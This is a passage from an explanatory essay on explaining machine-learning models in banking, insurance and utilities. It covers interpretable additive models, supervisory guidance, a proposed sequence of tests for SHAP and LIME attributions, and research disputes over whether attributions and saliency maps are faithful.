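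There is less evidence from energy companies, and it is mixed. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. The methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models let her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the German demand forecasts described earlier, by contrast, linear regression had more than twice the error of the neural network. Meter inspection looks more like the New York case because its inputs are mostly meaningful columns in a table, but a utility would have to measure the difference in performance between models on its own inspection visits.

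Some lenders and insurers could combine interpretable and complex models. One hybrid scorecard extracts useful rules from boosted trees and adds them as extra terms to a logistic regression. Insurance supervisors' guidance, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers could use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones.

### Objections and replies

Images and raw signals are the hardest case for Rudin, who accepts that deep networks have a large advantage there. She proposes a network whose classifications can be explained by comparison with past images. During training, it selects parts of those images as typical of each class. It then compares parts of a new image with these examples and classifies the image by a weighted sum of the similarities. An inspector of solar cells could see a dark line in the new image next to the old crack that the network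 had matched it with. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, and her main example is recognising birds. The inspector still couldn't see why the network had counted the line and the crack as similar, and the match might have been based on brightness rather than shape.

An additive model can also grow too large to read. With the 433 columns in Uddin and Aziz's data, an EBM could have 433 single tables, plus tables chosen from 93,528 possible pairs. Krishnamoorthy lists the size of the EBM's tables as its drawback. The compact model in the same study has roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts than boosted trees, but it was slightly less accurate than the EBM. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) suggests training a full EBM first and then letting experts prune it, although pruning also reduces accuracy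 somewhat. Pruning helps the auditor more than the analyst, who only needs the largest contributions to one score.

EBMs usually choose which pairs of inputs to model by looking at the errors left after fitting the single-input tables. Krishnamoorthy points out that this can miss two inputs that are harmless separately but suspicious together, a plausible pattern in fraud.

Correlated inputs make the contributions less stable. In the meter score, a large fall in consumption usually occurs together with low consumption compared with similar customers. If the two always occurred together, the program could give them 40 and 25 points, or 25 and 40, and predict equally well. Retraining could then change a household's top reason without changing its score. *BAM* (2026) cites methods that penalise this kind of overlap during training.

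Rudin acknowledges the instability and sees an advantage in it, because experts can choose whichever of the equally good models makes most sense to them. That is a reasonable reply for a developer, but it may be less satisfying to a refused applicant, since another equally accurate and readable model would have produced a different reason. With an interpretable model, the stated reason is guaranteed to be the one the model used, but the data may support other reasons equally well.

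Finally, a bank may have bought its model from a vendor that keeps the workings secret. Rudin counts such a model as a black box even if it is simple, and she thinks vendors have little incentive to change because a short list of rules is hard to sell. Her milder proposal is to require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A bank could require this report in its vendor contracts without waiting for a law, or fit an EBM to its own past cases and compare it with the vendor's model.

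Vendors often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that people can't game a well-designed credit score, because the way to improve it is to become a better borrower. This may hold for loans, but a thief can lower his fraud score by splitting one large transfer into several small ones. An interpretable model doesn't have to be public, though. A bank can keep its fraud model from customers and still let its analysts and auditors read every table.

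## The case for testing each attribution before a reviewer sees it

A bank may keep a complex model because it catches more fraud, or because a vendor supplies it and nobody at the bank has built a readable one. The bank then has to decide what to show its analysts. People who hold the middle view would show them only attributions that have passed some tests. They treat an attribution like an instrument reading, which is useful evidence as long as somebody checks the instrument.

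Rudin points out that a person can't tell a good explanation from a bad one by looking at it. But a bank, unlike the analyst reviewing a flag, can rerun the model on altered cases and compare the results with what the attribution implies. If the bank withholds attributions that fail this test, some flags will reach the analyst without a reason.

### What supervisors ask for

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of explanation methods. Explanations can be unfaithful, unstable, or plausible but misleading, and they may not hold for a wider population. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, which makes the other four limits hard to deal with.

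The four researchers suggest that supervisors let firms use complex models that are harder to explain if they perform clearly better. In return, supervisors would require several explanation methods, frequent tests of stability and repeatability (some by outsiders), and closer human oversight. The researchers also suggest circuit breakers, which automatically halt a model in extreme conditions. Their stability tests apply to the model's outputs, so a fraud model that gives the Sunday transfer 580 every time would pass even if Kernel SHAP named a different top reason on each run. The researchers' views are their own and don't commit the Bank for International Settlements.

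American bank supervisors ask for less. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, replacing the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The agencies note that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models than examining their theory. This gives a bank a reason to calculate attributions when it validates a model, but the agencies describe no test for the attributions themselves.

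SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standard. The agencies won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves), so a bank that uses a language model to turn SHAP values into sentences must set its own controls for that step.

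The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Kernel SHAP, which estimates shares by regression, arguably fits this definition. If so, a bank that follows the guidance should validate its explanation program as well as its fraud model.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 voluntary practices on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB advises firms to favour explainable models where appropriate and to add controls where transparency is limited. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that how closely humans oversee a system should depend partly on how explainable it is.

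The June draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is more specific about attributions. The FSB advised firms not to rely too heavily on one explanation method and to combine two or more where appropriate. It warned that explanations can depend on assumptions and on correlations between inputs. It accepted limited explainability more readily in some fraud detection than in credit decisions. It said firms should consider a more explainable system, even one that performed worse, if other controls couldn't bring the risk within their tolerance. This is close to Rudin's position.

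The draft also describes Project Noor, in which the Bank for International Settlements and three national authorities are building a prototype that supervisors could themselves use to examine firms' models. For now, firms are largely free to choose how they test attributions, and most of the candidate tests come from research.

### Checking the sum and repeating the run

The cheapest test applies to SHAP and other methods whose shares must add up:

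|baseline + sum of shares − score| ≤ tolerance

The tolerance allows for rounding. A correct total doesn't make the individual shares correct, as the swapped shares for the Sunday transfer showed, but the test does catch clerical faults. For example, if the bank installs a new model on Monday and the explanation program still loads Friday's version, the shares will add up to Friday's score instead of Monday's.

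The test also catches mismatched scales. The refused loan applicant's shares added up to 2.6 in log-odds, while her chance of default was about 35 percentage points higher than the first approved applicant's. A file that paired those shares with the two probabilities would fail. The test can't detect an unsuitable baseline, because the program calculates the baseline score from the same reference data as the shares. It doesn't apply to LIME, whose weights don't have to add up to a particular total.

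For methods that sample, the bank can repeat the calculation with different random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws, and the same seed always produces the same draws. The measure is

spread(i) = standard deviation of input i's attribution over the repeated runs

The spread between runs can change the order of the reasons if it is large compared with the gaps between them. SHAP gave the Sunday transfer's new payee 210 points, the amount 150 and the late hour 130. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 15 points, with independent, normally distributed errors. About one run in six would then rank the late hour above the amount, while the new payee would almost always stay first. If the program averaged ten runs, only about one result in 700 would swap the amount and the hour.

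An attribution method can give the same result on every run and still be wrong. TreeSHAP uses no random draws, so it always passes a test that compares repeated runs, and so does any sampling method if the bank fixes the seed. A fixed seed lets an auditor reproduce the attributions, but the bank has to vary the seed to learn how much they depend on the random draws.

### Removing the top inputs

If an attribution has found what drives the score, removing its top-ranked inputs should lower the score more than removing inputs at random. For the top k inputs, the measure is

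advantage(k) = fall in score without the top k − average fall without k random inputs

The made-up additive score for electricity meters gave the flat 40 points for its fall in consumption, 25 for low consumption compared with similar customers, and 0 for past losses in the building. Setting the points for the fall in consumption to zero lowers the score by 40, while doing the same to a randomly chosen factor lowers it by 21.7 on average, so an attribution that ranks the fall first has an advantage of 18.3. An attribution that ranked past losses first would have an advantage of −21.7.

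This test can fail a correct attribution when inputs duplicate each other. Suppose a fraud model scores a payment 100 if either "new payee" or "first payment to this account" is true, and 10 otherwise. For a payment with both, SHAP gives each 45 points. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 100, so both look irrelevant, but removing both lowers it to 10. The bank should therefore test several values of k, or treat duplicate inputs as one. It must also choose replacement values for the removed inputs, and a poor choice creates the same impossible cases that cause problems for SHAP.

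Outperforming random inputs is also an easy test to pass. Many fraud flags probably depend on the same few columns, so a program that printed "new payee, large amount" for every payment would often pass. A stricter test compares the effect of removing the payment's own top inputs with the effect of removing, from the same payment, the inputs that ranked highest for a different flagged payment. If the payment's own list doesn't lower the score more than the other list, the attribution may describe the model in general and add little about this payment.

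### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues defined two more general measures in 2019. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in score that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

infidelity = average over changes I of [ sum over i of I(i) × φ(i) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here f is the model, x is the case, φ(i) is the attribution for input i, and I(i) is the amount by which the tester lowers that input. Lowering a yes-or-no input by 1 removes it. For the amount in pounds, the tester must first convert the SHAP share into points per pound, because the formula multiplies the attribution by the size of the change.

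Three attributions for the two-input fraud score predict the effects of removing inputs as follows, with each of the three removals counting equally:

| Attribution: payee, amount | Payee removed (actual fall 70) | Amount removed (actual fall 60) | Both removed (actual fall 90) | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: 50, 40 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 267 |
| LIME, very narrow: 70, 60 | 70 | 60 | 130 | 533 |
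| Lowest possible: 56.7, 46.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 103.3 | 178 |

SHAP does better than the narrow version of LIME here, but if the tester removes only one input at a time, LIME's infidelity is zero and SHAP's is 400. The result depends on which changes the tester makes, just as LIME's attribution depends on its weights. The attribution with the lowest infidelity fails the sum test, because its shares add up to 103.3 instead of 90, the difference to explain.

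Sensitivity measures how far the attribution can move when the case changes slightly:

sensitivity = largest ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over cases y within distance r of x

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two lists of attributions. The tester chooses r and has to decide how many pounds count as the same distance as one hour.

Suppose that, for this customer, an amount becomes "unusually large" at £6,000. A transfer of £6,200 to a new payee gets attributions of 50 and 40, while one of £5,990 gets 30 and 0. A difference of £210 has moved the attribution by about 45 points, but the score has also dropped from 100 to 40, so a faithful explanation had to change. A program that printed "45, 45" for every payment would have a sensitivity of zero. High sensitivity is more worrying when the attribution changes a lot but the score hardly changes.

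### Scrambled models and planted rules

In a *randomisation test*, the bank destroys what the model has learned and recalculates the attributions. For a neural network, it replaces the weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or all at once. For boosted trees, it can shuffle the fraud labels among past payments and retrain the model. It then measures how closely the old and new attributions agree, for example by correlating their rankings. If a heatmap of a solar cell looks much the same after the network's weights are randomised, an inspector should not take it as evidence that the network detected a crack.

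A pass shows only that the attribution depends on the model. A faulty program that always swapped the shares of the first two columns would still pass, because its results would change when the bank scrambled the model.

Planted rules can expose that fault. The bank copies its past payments, adds a meaningless column such as a random digit, and relabels every payment with a 7 in that column as fraud. It trains a copy of the model on this data and checks that the model has learned the rule, by changing the digit and seeing whether the score falls. It then counts how often the attribution ranks the digit first:

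success rate = cases in which the planted input comes first / cases that the planted rule flags

Hertel and colleagues ran a related test by generating electricity demand from a formula, and Chen, Yu and colleagues ran one by simulating voltage faults at known positions. The weakness of planting rules is that they are usually simpler than the patterns a model learns from real fraud. If the bank plants a rule that needs two inputs, such as a 7 on a weekend, an explanation should name both, but the rule doesn't determine how many points each should get. A success also applies only to the copy of the model, and the working model may combine its inputs in more complicated ways.

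### Comparing methods

The simplest measure of agreement between two methods is

overlap(k) = number of inputs on both top-k lists / k

With k = 2, SHAP and LIME agree completely on the fraud score, although their attribution values differ. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a regression to altered copies of the case, so unrealistic copies can distort both explanations.

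Two methods can disagree without either having failed. Independent and conditional removal, for example, can give different shares because they answer different questions. The bank should decide which question its analysts need answered before it compares methods. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a disagreement comes from a faulty method or from the difference in questions.

### Changing a named reason

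The most direct test of a reason on an analyst's screen is to change that input, rerun the model and see whether the flag disappears:

reason i passes if f(x with input i changed) < threshold

The two-input fraud score flags payments at 60, and this transfer scored 100. Changing the new payee to a known one lowers the score to 30, and changing the large amount to a usual one lowers it to 40. Either change clears the flag, so both reasons pass the test, but the test doesn't show that either is the principal one.

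An accurate screen would give one joint reason, "large payment to a new payee", without ranking its parts, because neither part is enough alone to trigger the flag. Removing the new payee lowers the score by 10 points more than removing the large payment does, but this difference doesn't affect the flag, so it doesn't make the new payee the main reason.

The test can also reject good reasons. Suppose this transfer also involves malware on the phone, for which the model adds 80 points, bringing the score to 180. Removing the malware leaves 100, removing the new payee leaves 110, and removing the large amount leaves 120. No single change clears the flag, so all three reasons fail. The bank can detect this by adding reasons to the baseline payment instead. Malware alone raises the score from 10 to 90, and the new payee and large amount together raise it to 100. Either is enough for a flag, so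 the analyst should see both.

SHAP attributed 150 of the Sunday transfer's 580 points to its amount, which suggests that a payment of a usual size would have scored 430 and passed under the merchant's limit of 500. Only rerunning the model with a usual amount can confirm this, so attributions can't replace this test. The bank also has to define "usual size", perhaps as the customer's median payment, and should do so in advance for all customers.

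The Spanish utility selects customers by rank, so it would have to compare the household's changed score with that of the highest-ranked customer it didn't select. The equivalent test for a heatmap is to cover the highlighted region with something that looks like an undamaged cell and run the network again.

### The order of the checks

The following sequence is a proposal. The tests come from research, and some of the responses come from supervisors, but combining them in this order and applying some of them to every flag is not documented industry practice.

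| When | Check | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Once per model | Scramble the model | Stop using the explanation method with this model |
| Once per model | Plant rules | Repair or replace the method, or limit it to the kinds of rule it found |
| Once per model, on past flags | Remove top inputs; measure infidelity and sensitivity | Review the method, the baseline and the grouping of related inputs |
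| Once per model, on past flags | Repeat runs | Draw more samples until the leading reasons settle |
| Once per model, on past flags | Compare with another method | Find the cause before release |
| Every flag | Match versions and check the sum | Recalculate, and withhold the attribution if it fails again |
| Every flag, if the method samples | Repeat runs | Draw more samples, or show close reasons as tied |
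| Every flag | Change the named reasons, separately and together | Reword them as a joint reason, list separate grounds, or drop them |

Scrambling comes first because the other results hardly matter if the attribution doesn't depend on the model. The bank has to repeat the "once per model" checks whenever it changes the model, the reference data or the explanation program.

A failed attribution doesn't clear the flag, because the transfer still scored 580 and the fault may lie entirely in the explanation. The analyst should see the score, the payment data and a note that no attribution passed the test, and then investigate as she would without one. Attributions will probably fail most often where many inputs interact, so analysts will get the least help with some of the hardest payments, and the bank should allow them more time for these.

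If the share of failures exceeds a set limit, the bank should stop showing attributions for that model until somebody finds the cause. This extends the circuit breaker that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for models. The bank should choose the limit before it sees the results, so that it doesn't adjust the limit until its explanations pass. The FSB draft recommends the same for model performance thresholds.

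The draft also describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model didn't consistently outperform the existing one, including on stability, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. The bank therefore postponed the new model and kept the old one. Its tests concerned the model's performance, but a bank could respond in the same way when explanations fail their tests.

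The checks on each flag need not take long. When an explanation names three reasons, seven runs of the model are enough to change each one, change all three together, and add each to the baseline payment. Testing the pairs in both directions takes six more. Repeating Kernel SHAP ten times takes far more computation, but the bank needs explanations only for flagged payments. The online merchant approved 82 percent of purchases automatically, so a bank with similar limits could skip the checks for about four payments in five.

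### The explanation record

An auditor who opens the file two years later needs enough to repeat the calculation and to judge the analyst by what she knew at the time. For each flag, the audit trail should store:

- the version of the model and of the explanation program, with all settings
- the inputs exactly as the model received them
- the baseline data, or a reference to a locked copy
- the random seed or seeds and the number of samples
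- every raw attribution, including negative ones, before rounding or translation into words
- the result of each test, including failures, and the limits in force
- what the reviewer saw on the screen
- what the reviewer decided, when, and why.

The settings matter because "TreeSHAP" covers more than one calculation, and these can rank the reasons differently. The raw values and what the screen displayed need separate entries because they may differ. If the screen showed only the three largest reasons, the analyst never saw the −30 for the familiar phone, and an auditor shouldn't assume she ignored it.

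A bank might prefer to store only the inputs and recalculate the explanation if someone complains. This works only if the bank has also kept the old model, program and baseline. Otherwise, it will produce a new explanation, perhaps a better one, that nobody used when deciding about the payment.

Parts of this record match existing practice. The FSB draft describes large international banks that keep a central inventory of their AI systems, with each system's purpose, risk rating, dependencies and approvals, and some banks with fewer systems that use spreadsheets. It also says firms can document data sources, known limitations and test findings, and it recommends tracking when staff override a model and looking for patterns. But the proposed record has one entry per flag, rather than one per system as in an inventory. It also stores the seed, the attribution tests and the screen, which goes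 beyond what the draft lists.

The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises findings that the FCA published in October 2026 from its work with British firms. Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving their uses of AI, which is a simpler step than testing each attribution. The lack of a process left gaps in documentation and auditability. The FCA proposed no new rules in response.

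### Tests without a right answer

Critics can object that these tests lack a ground truth. The Federal Reserve and other agencies recommend comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, and a bank can do that for a fraud score once it learns whether the builder existed. But no later event will show whether 210 points was the right attribution for the new payee. The tests also conflict. SHAP passes the sum test but has worse infidelity than an attribution that fails it, and the bank can reverse the ranking of SHAP and LIME by choosing different changes to the inputs. Passing the tests may mean little if they can support either method.

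Much of this conflict comes from testing different claims. "With a known payee, this transfer would not have been flagged" is a claim about the model, and one rerun settles it for the stated replacement. "The payee contributed 50 points" includes a decision to split the interaction equally, and no experiment on the model can show that an equal split is right. The bank can avoid much of the problem by showing analysts only claims that a rerun can test, using SHAP to find candidate reasons and reruns to confirm them. This is sensible for a model with 433 inputs, where testing every pair would take 93,528 reruns, but it means no longer treating the shares themselves as the reasons.

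The objection is harder to answer when the bank has an interest in the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite evidence that people can manipulate black-box models to produce misleading explanations, and arguments that post-hoc explanations fail when the parties are in dispute. A bank that wants to defend a decision could choose the method, the replacement values and the tests that suit it. Fixing all three in advance makes this harder, as does having the tests run by people who didn't build the model and have the standing to demand changes, which the American agencies call "effective challenge". A customer who distrusts the bank may still want an outside tester.

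Rudin's supporters can also point to the cost of the tests. An additive model passes the sum test by construction, gives the same contributions on every run, and needs no scrambling to show that its contributions come from the model. The bank would still have to choose a baseline and check what happens when a named reason changes, but it could skip most of the other testing. It should count that saving when comparing the two kinds of model. A small lender with one credit model may find an additive model cheaper than maintaining the tests, while a large card issuer may catch enough extra fraud with a more complex model to cover their cost.

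## Does an attribution describe what the model did?

Suppose a utility's model scores a transformer at 70 for risk of failure. The average score is 20, the utility flags anything above 50, and SHAP attributes 25 points to the input "inspected four times this year". An engineer could take this to mean that the inspections moved the score up from the average, that the utility would not have flagged the transformer if it had fewer inspections on record, or that frequent inspections make transformers fail.

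The claim about failure is absurd, because crews inspect a transformer more often when something about it already worries them. But "oil temperature: +25" would look the same on her screen, and it is tempting to read that as a cause of failure. Most research on whether attributions are faithful concerns the claim about the decision, and examines whether an attribution shows how changing an input would change that decision.

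### Three loan models with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a largely negative answer for SHAP. A made-up loan model whose only input is income shows why. The reference applicants are evenly split among income levels 0, 1 and 2, and the applicant in question is at level 1.

| Model | Risk at level 0 | Risk at level 1 | Risk at level 2 | Average | Attribution to income |
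|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Flat | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Rising | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 0 |

Income is the only input, so its attribution is the whole difference between her score and the average, which is zero in every row. Yet a rise in income to level 2 would lower her risk in the falling model, leave it unchanged in the flat one and raise it in the rising one. If the lender tells her only that income contributed nothing, she can't know which of these applies.

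An attribution can also change without any change in the applicant's own score. Suppose the falling model scored applicants at level 0 as 0 instead of 90. The average would drop to 30 and income's attribution would become +30, although the scores at levels 1 and 2 would stay the same. Her income would then seem to raise her risk score, even though earning more would still halve it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any method that meets two conditions, *completeness* and *linearity*. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency condition. Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case. The proof covers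 SHAP with independent removal, and they expect a similar result for conditional removal. It doesn't cover LIME or Grad-CAM, which are not complete, or LRP, which divides the whole score instead of its difference from a baseline.

If a method meets both conditions, then for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, there is a model that behaves that way and receives that attribution. The proof constructs this model much as the table does, by adjusting scores far from the applicant until the average reaches the required value.

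### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose an analyst has to decide, from the attribution alone, whether more income would raise or lower the risk. The main theorem says that for any rule she might follow,

chance of a right answer for the worst falling model + chance of a right answer for the worst rising model ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "lowers" gives 1 + 0, so guessing reaches the limit. She can't beat it because, as the table shows, she gets a zero for both the falling and the rising model, so any answer she gives is right for one and wrong for the other.

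This is a worst-case result. It means that an attribution can't guarantee to mislead analysts less than half the time unless they know more about the model, not that SHAP misleads them half the time on the models banks use. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a milder result about averages, for models of the form a × xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

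The main theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary over some range around the case, with at least some reference cases outside that range. Formally, the input must be continuous, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for a discrete input with more than a few values. (The example with three levels of income illustrates the argument but falls outside the theorem.) Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in the ways the analyst is trying to tell apart, and to continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this assumption, but a linear regression doesn't because its slope is the same everywhere. An analyst who knows the average income can therefore usually calculate a linear regression's slope from the attribution.

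XGBoost produces steps instead of straight lines, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to it. But a decision tree or an explainable boosting machine can reproduce every row of the income table, so a lender that follows Rudin's advice has the same problem if it tells the applicant only her own contribution. That lender can, however, print the whole table for income, which lets her read off what a rise in income would do.

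Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on real data, using five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks, picked 20 test cases and changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They then checked whether the attributions correctly predicted the direction of the change in output and identified the inputs that mattered most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because the tests involved small changes to each case. On images, no method did much better than guessing. The experiments did not include boosted trees, the type of model that British financial firms use most.

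Nobody designed SHAP to predict the effect of a small change in an input, but people use it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on measured survival.

### Asking the model directly

Their remedy is to decide exactly what the user needs to know and then run the model until it gives the answer. For the income example, two reruns are enough, at levels 0 and 2. For a continuous input, the program can try random values within a range and conclude that the input matters if any of them changes the output noticeably. This never raises a false alarm. Its chance of detecting a real effect is at least

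1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

where n is the number of reruns, δ is the range, ε is the smallest change in output that counts, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε at 0.01, δ at 0.05 and L at 1, five reruns give a 92 percent chance. If ten inputs can all move at once, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a chance of about 90 percent.

A bank rarely knows L, and boosted trees have no such limit because their scores jump. Trees are still easier to check, because their scores change only at the thresholds stored in their splits. The bank can test one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds and get a complete answer for that input.

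Customers can rely on the answer only while every other input stays the same, but their circumstances change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe an applicant aged 32 who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan with $14,000. She gets a small pay rise, saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. She assumes that the advice still holds now that she is older and better paid, and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. With a complex model, any of these assumptions can be false even though the bank's rerun was correct.

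Günther and colleagues would require the bank to work out where its advice holds and print the limits on an "explanation card". In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German loan data, the bank uses the card to advise an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks, and to warn her that this works only as long as she does not also open a checking account. She would not have guessed this odd condition from the advice alone.

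### Irrelevant inputs with large shares

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) criticize SHAP on logical grounds in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Such a set is minimal if removing any input from it breaks the guarantee. They call an input *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal set and *irrelevant* otherwise, and they argue that SHAP can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

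*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two yes-or-no inputs, here called X and Y, and the case to explain is the top row.

| X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Once X is 1, the output is 1 whatever Y is, so X is relevant and Y is not. But if all four rows are equally common in the reference data, SHAP gives X a score of 0 and Y a score of 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Fixing X first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing Y first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and then fixing X lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. X's gain and loss average to 0. Fixing Y adds 0.5 if done first and 0 if done second, for an average of 0.25.

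Marques-Silva and Huang give the example of a model with four yes-or-no inputs that returns 1 only if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. Changing the first input then leaves the output at 0, while changing any one of the others makes it 1. SHAP nevertheless gives the irrelevant first input the largest value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

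They then checked all 65,534 rules of this kind that don't always return the same answer. For 61.7 percent of the rules, SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in at least one case. But this happened in at most about 10 percent of all cases, and an irrelevant input ranked first in under 0.2 percent. Most of these rules are arbitrary patterns that no lender would use, so these rates can't be used to predict how often SHAP would misrank inputs in a bank.

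*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that SHAP and relevance measure different things, arguing that a measure of importance can't sensibly give zero to an input that decides the output. It adds that early advocates of Shapley values had promised that only inputs without influence would get zero contributions.

The reply still seems sound as a defence of the mathematics. Shapley's dummy condition gives zero to an input that makes no difference to any group, and Y does make a difference while X is unknown, because when X is 0, Y determines whether the output is −0.5 or 1.5. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of v, the function that gives each group of inputs its value. The reply is a much weaker defence of what appears on an analyst's screen, because an analyst who saw "X: 0" would wrongly conclude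 that X had no bearing on the output.

The critics have since narrowed their objection, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) faults SHAP's choice of v but keeps Shapley's rule for dividing it. Its corrected v is 1 if a group's values guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. X then gets 1 and Y gets 0. In the two-input fraud score, the new payee and the large amount get half each, because only the two together guarantee the flag. If the phone also carries the malware worth 80 points, the malware gets two-thirds and the other two get a sixth each, because the malware guarantees the flag by itself and the other two still guarantee it together.

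Checking a guarantee means considering every value the other inputs could take, which requires too much computation when the model is complex. For such models, Létoffé and colleagues check only a sample of cases, such as the training data, so "guaranteed" means that no case in the sample contradicts the guarantee. They compared the corrected rankings with those of the standard SHAP program on eleven datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees and between 0.69 and 0.84 for single decision trees. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the single trees. The low agreement also counts against SHAP only if the reader wants to know which inputs guaranteed the output.

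### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

For heatmaps, the dispute has been mostly about randomisation tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised networks' weights and compared the maps before and after. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. The maps from guided backpropagation, a finer-grained gradient method, stayed much the same, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two together to produce a sharper map. Such maps tend to trace the edges in an image, which look convincing whatever the network has learned. A solar-cell inspector who chooses Guided Grad-CAM for its sharpness may therefore get a less faithful account of why the network flagged a cell.

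Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related fault in most of the LRP-type methods they examined, whose maps hardly depended on the network's later layers. This can happen under LRP's positive-only rule because each neuron passes its relevance down in positive shares, and repeated sharing evens out the differences. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 30 percent to the other. Relevance that starts entirely at the first output neuron is split 70 to 30 after one layer, 58 to 42 after two and 50.5 to 49.5 after five. Relevance that starts at the second output neuron gives the same figures reversed. After enough layers, the heatmaps for "cracked" and "normal" are nearly identical. LRP's basic rule allows negative shares, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

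Binder, who had helped to develop LRP, and colleagues objected to the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). Scrambling a network from the top down leaves the activations in its lower layers unchanged, and the strongest of these will probably still contribute strongly to the output through random weights. Even a faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. They also showed that maps of pure noise do well on the test, because one noise map never resembles another. The test ranked methods differently from evaluations based on how the output responds to altered pixels, and they concluded that nobody should use the randomisation test to rank methods.

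The objection undermines any ranking of methods by how much their maps change. But a map that doesn't reflect the layers in which the network separates "cracked" from "normal" still can't explain why the network predicted one rather than the other. A company can check for this without scrambling the weights, by drawing the map for each class. The wafer study described earlier found that the maps highlighted nearly the same area for all nine classes. It is still unsettled how much a faithful map should change when the weights do, and so where to set a pass mark.

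### Known answers, and loans without one

With artificial data, researchers know in advance which inputs matter. *VARSHAP* (2025), which promotes its own attribution method, describes a neural network trained on data with one irrelevant input. At a point near a sharp bend in the function, LIME assigned that input a substantial share of the attribution and SHAP assigned it almost none. Varying the input had no effect on the variance of the network's output, so LIME's attribution was wrong for the network as well as for the data.

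This is compatible with the experiments in which LIME beat SHAP, because the two tasks differ. With independent removal, SHAP should assign zero to an input that the network ignores everywhere, because the dummy condition requires it. That condition gives SHAP no advantage in predicting the effect of a small change to an input that the network does use. SHAP's accuracy also depends on how it is calculated. On the artificial demand data described earlier, the standard SHAP program gave wrong shares, which a more exact calculation mostly corrected.

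Real loans have no known correct explanation against which to check an attribution. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) studied a range of underwriting models built for the study. They tested commercial tools including those from Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI. According to FinRegLab, one of their measures was whether the tools gave consistent information on the same questions about the same models. The 2023 edition also covers how well such techniques help banks manage model risk.

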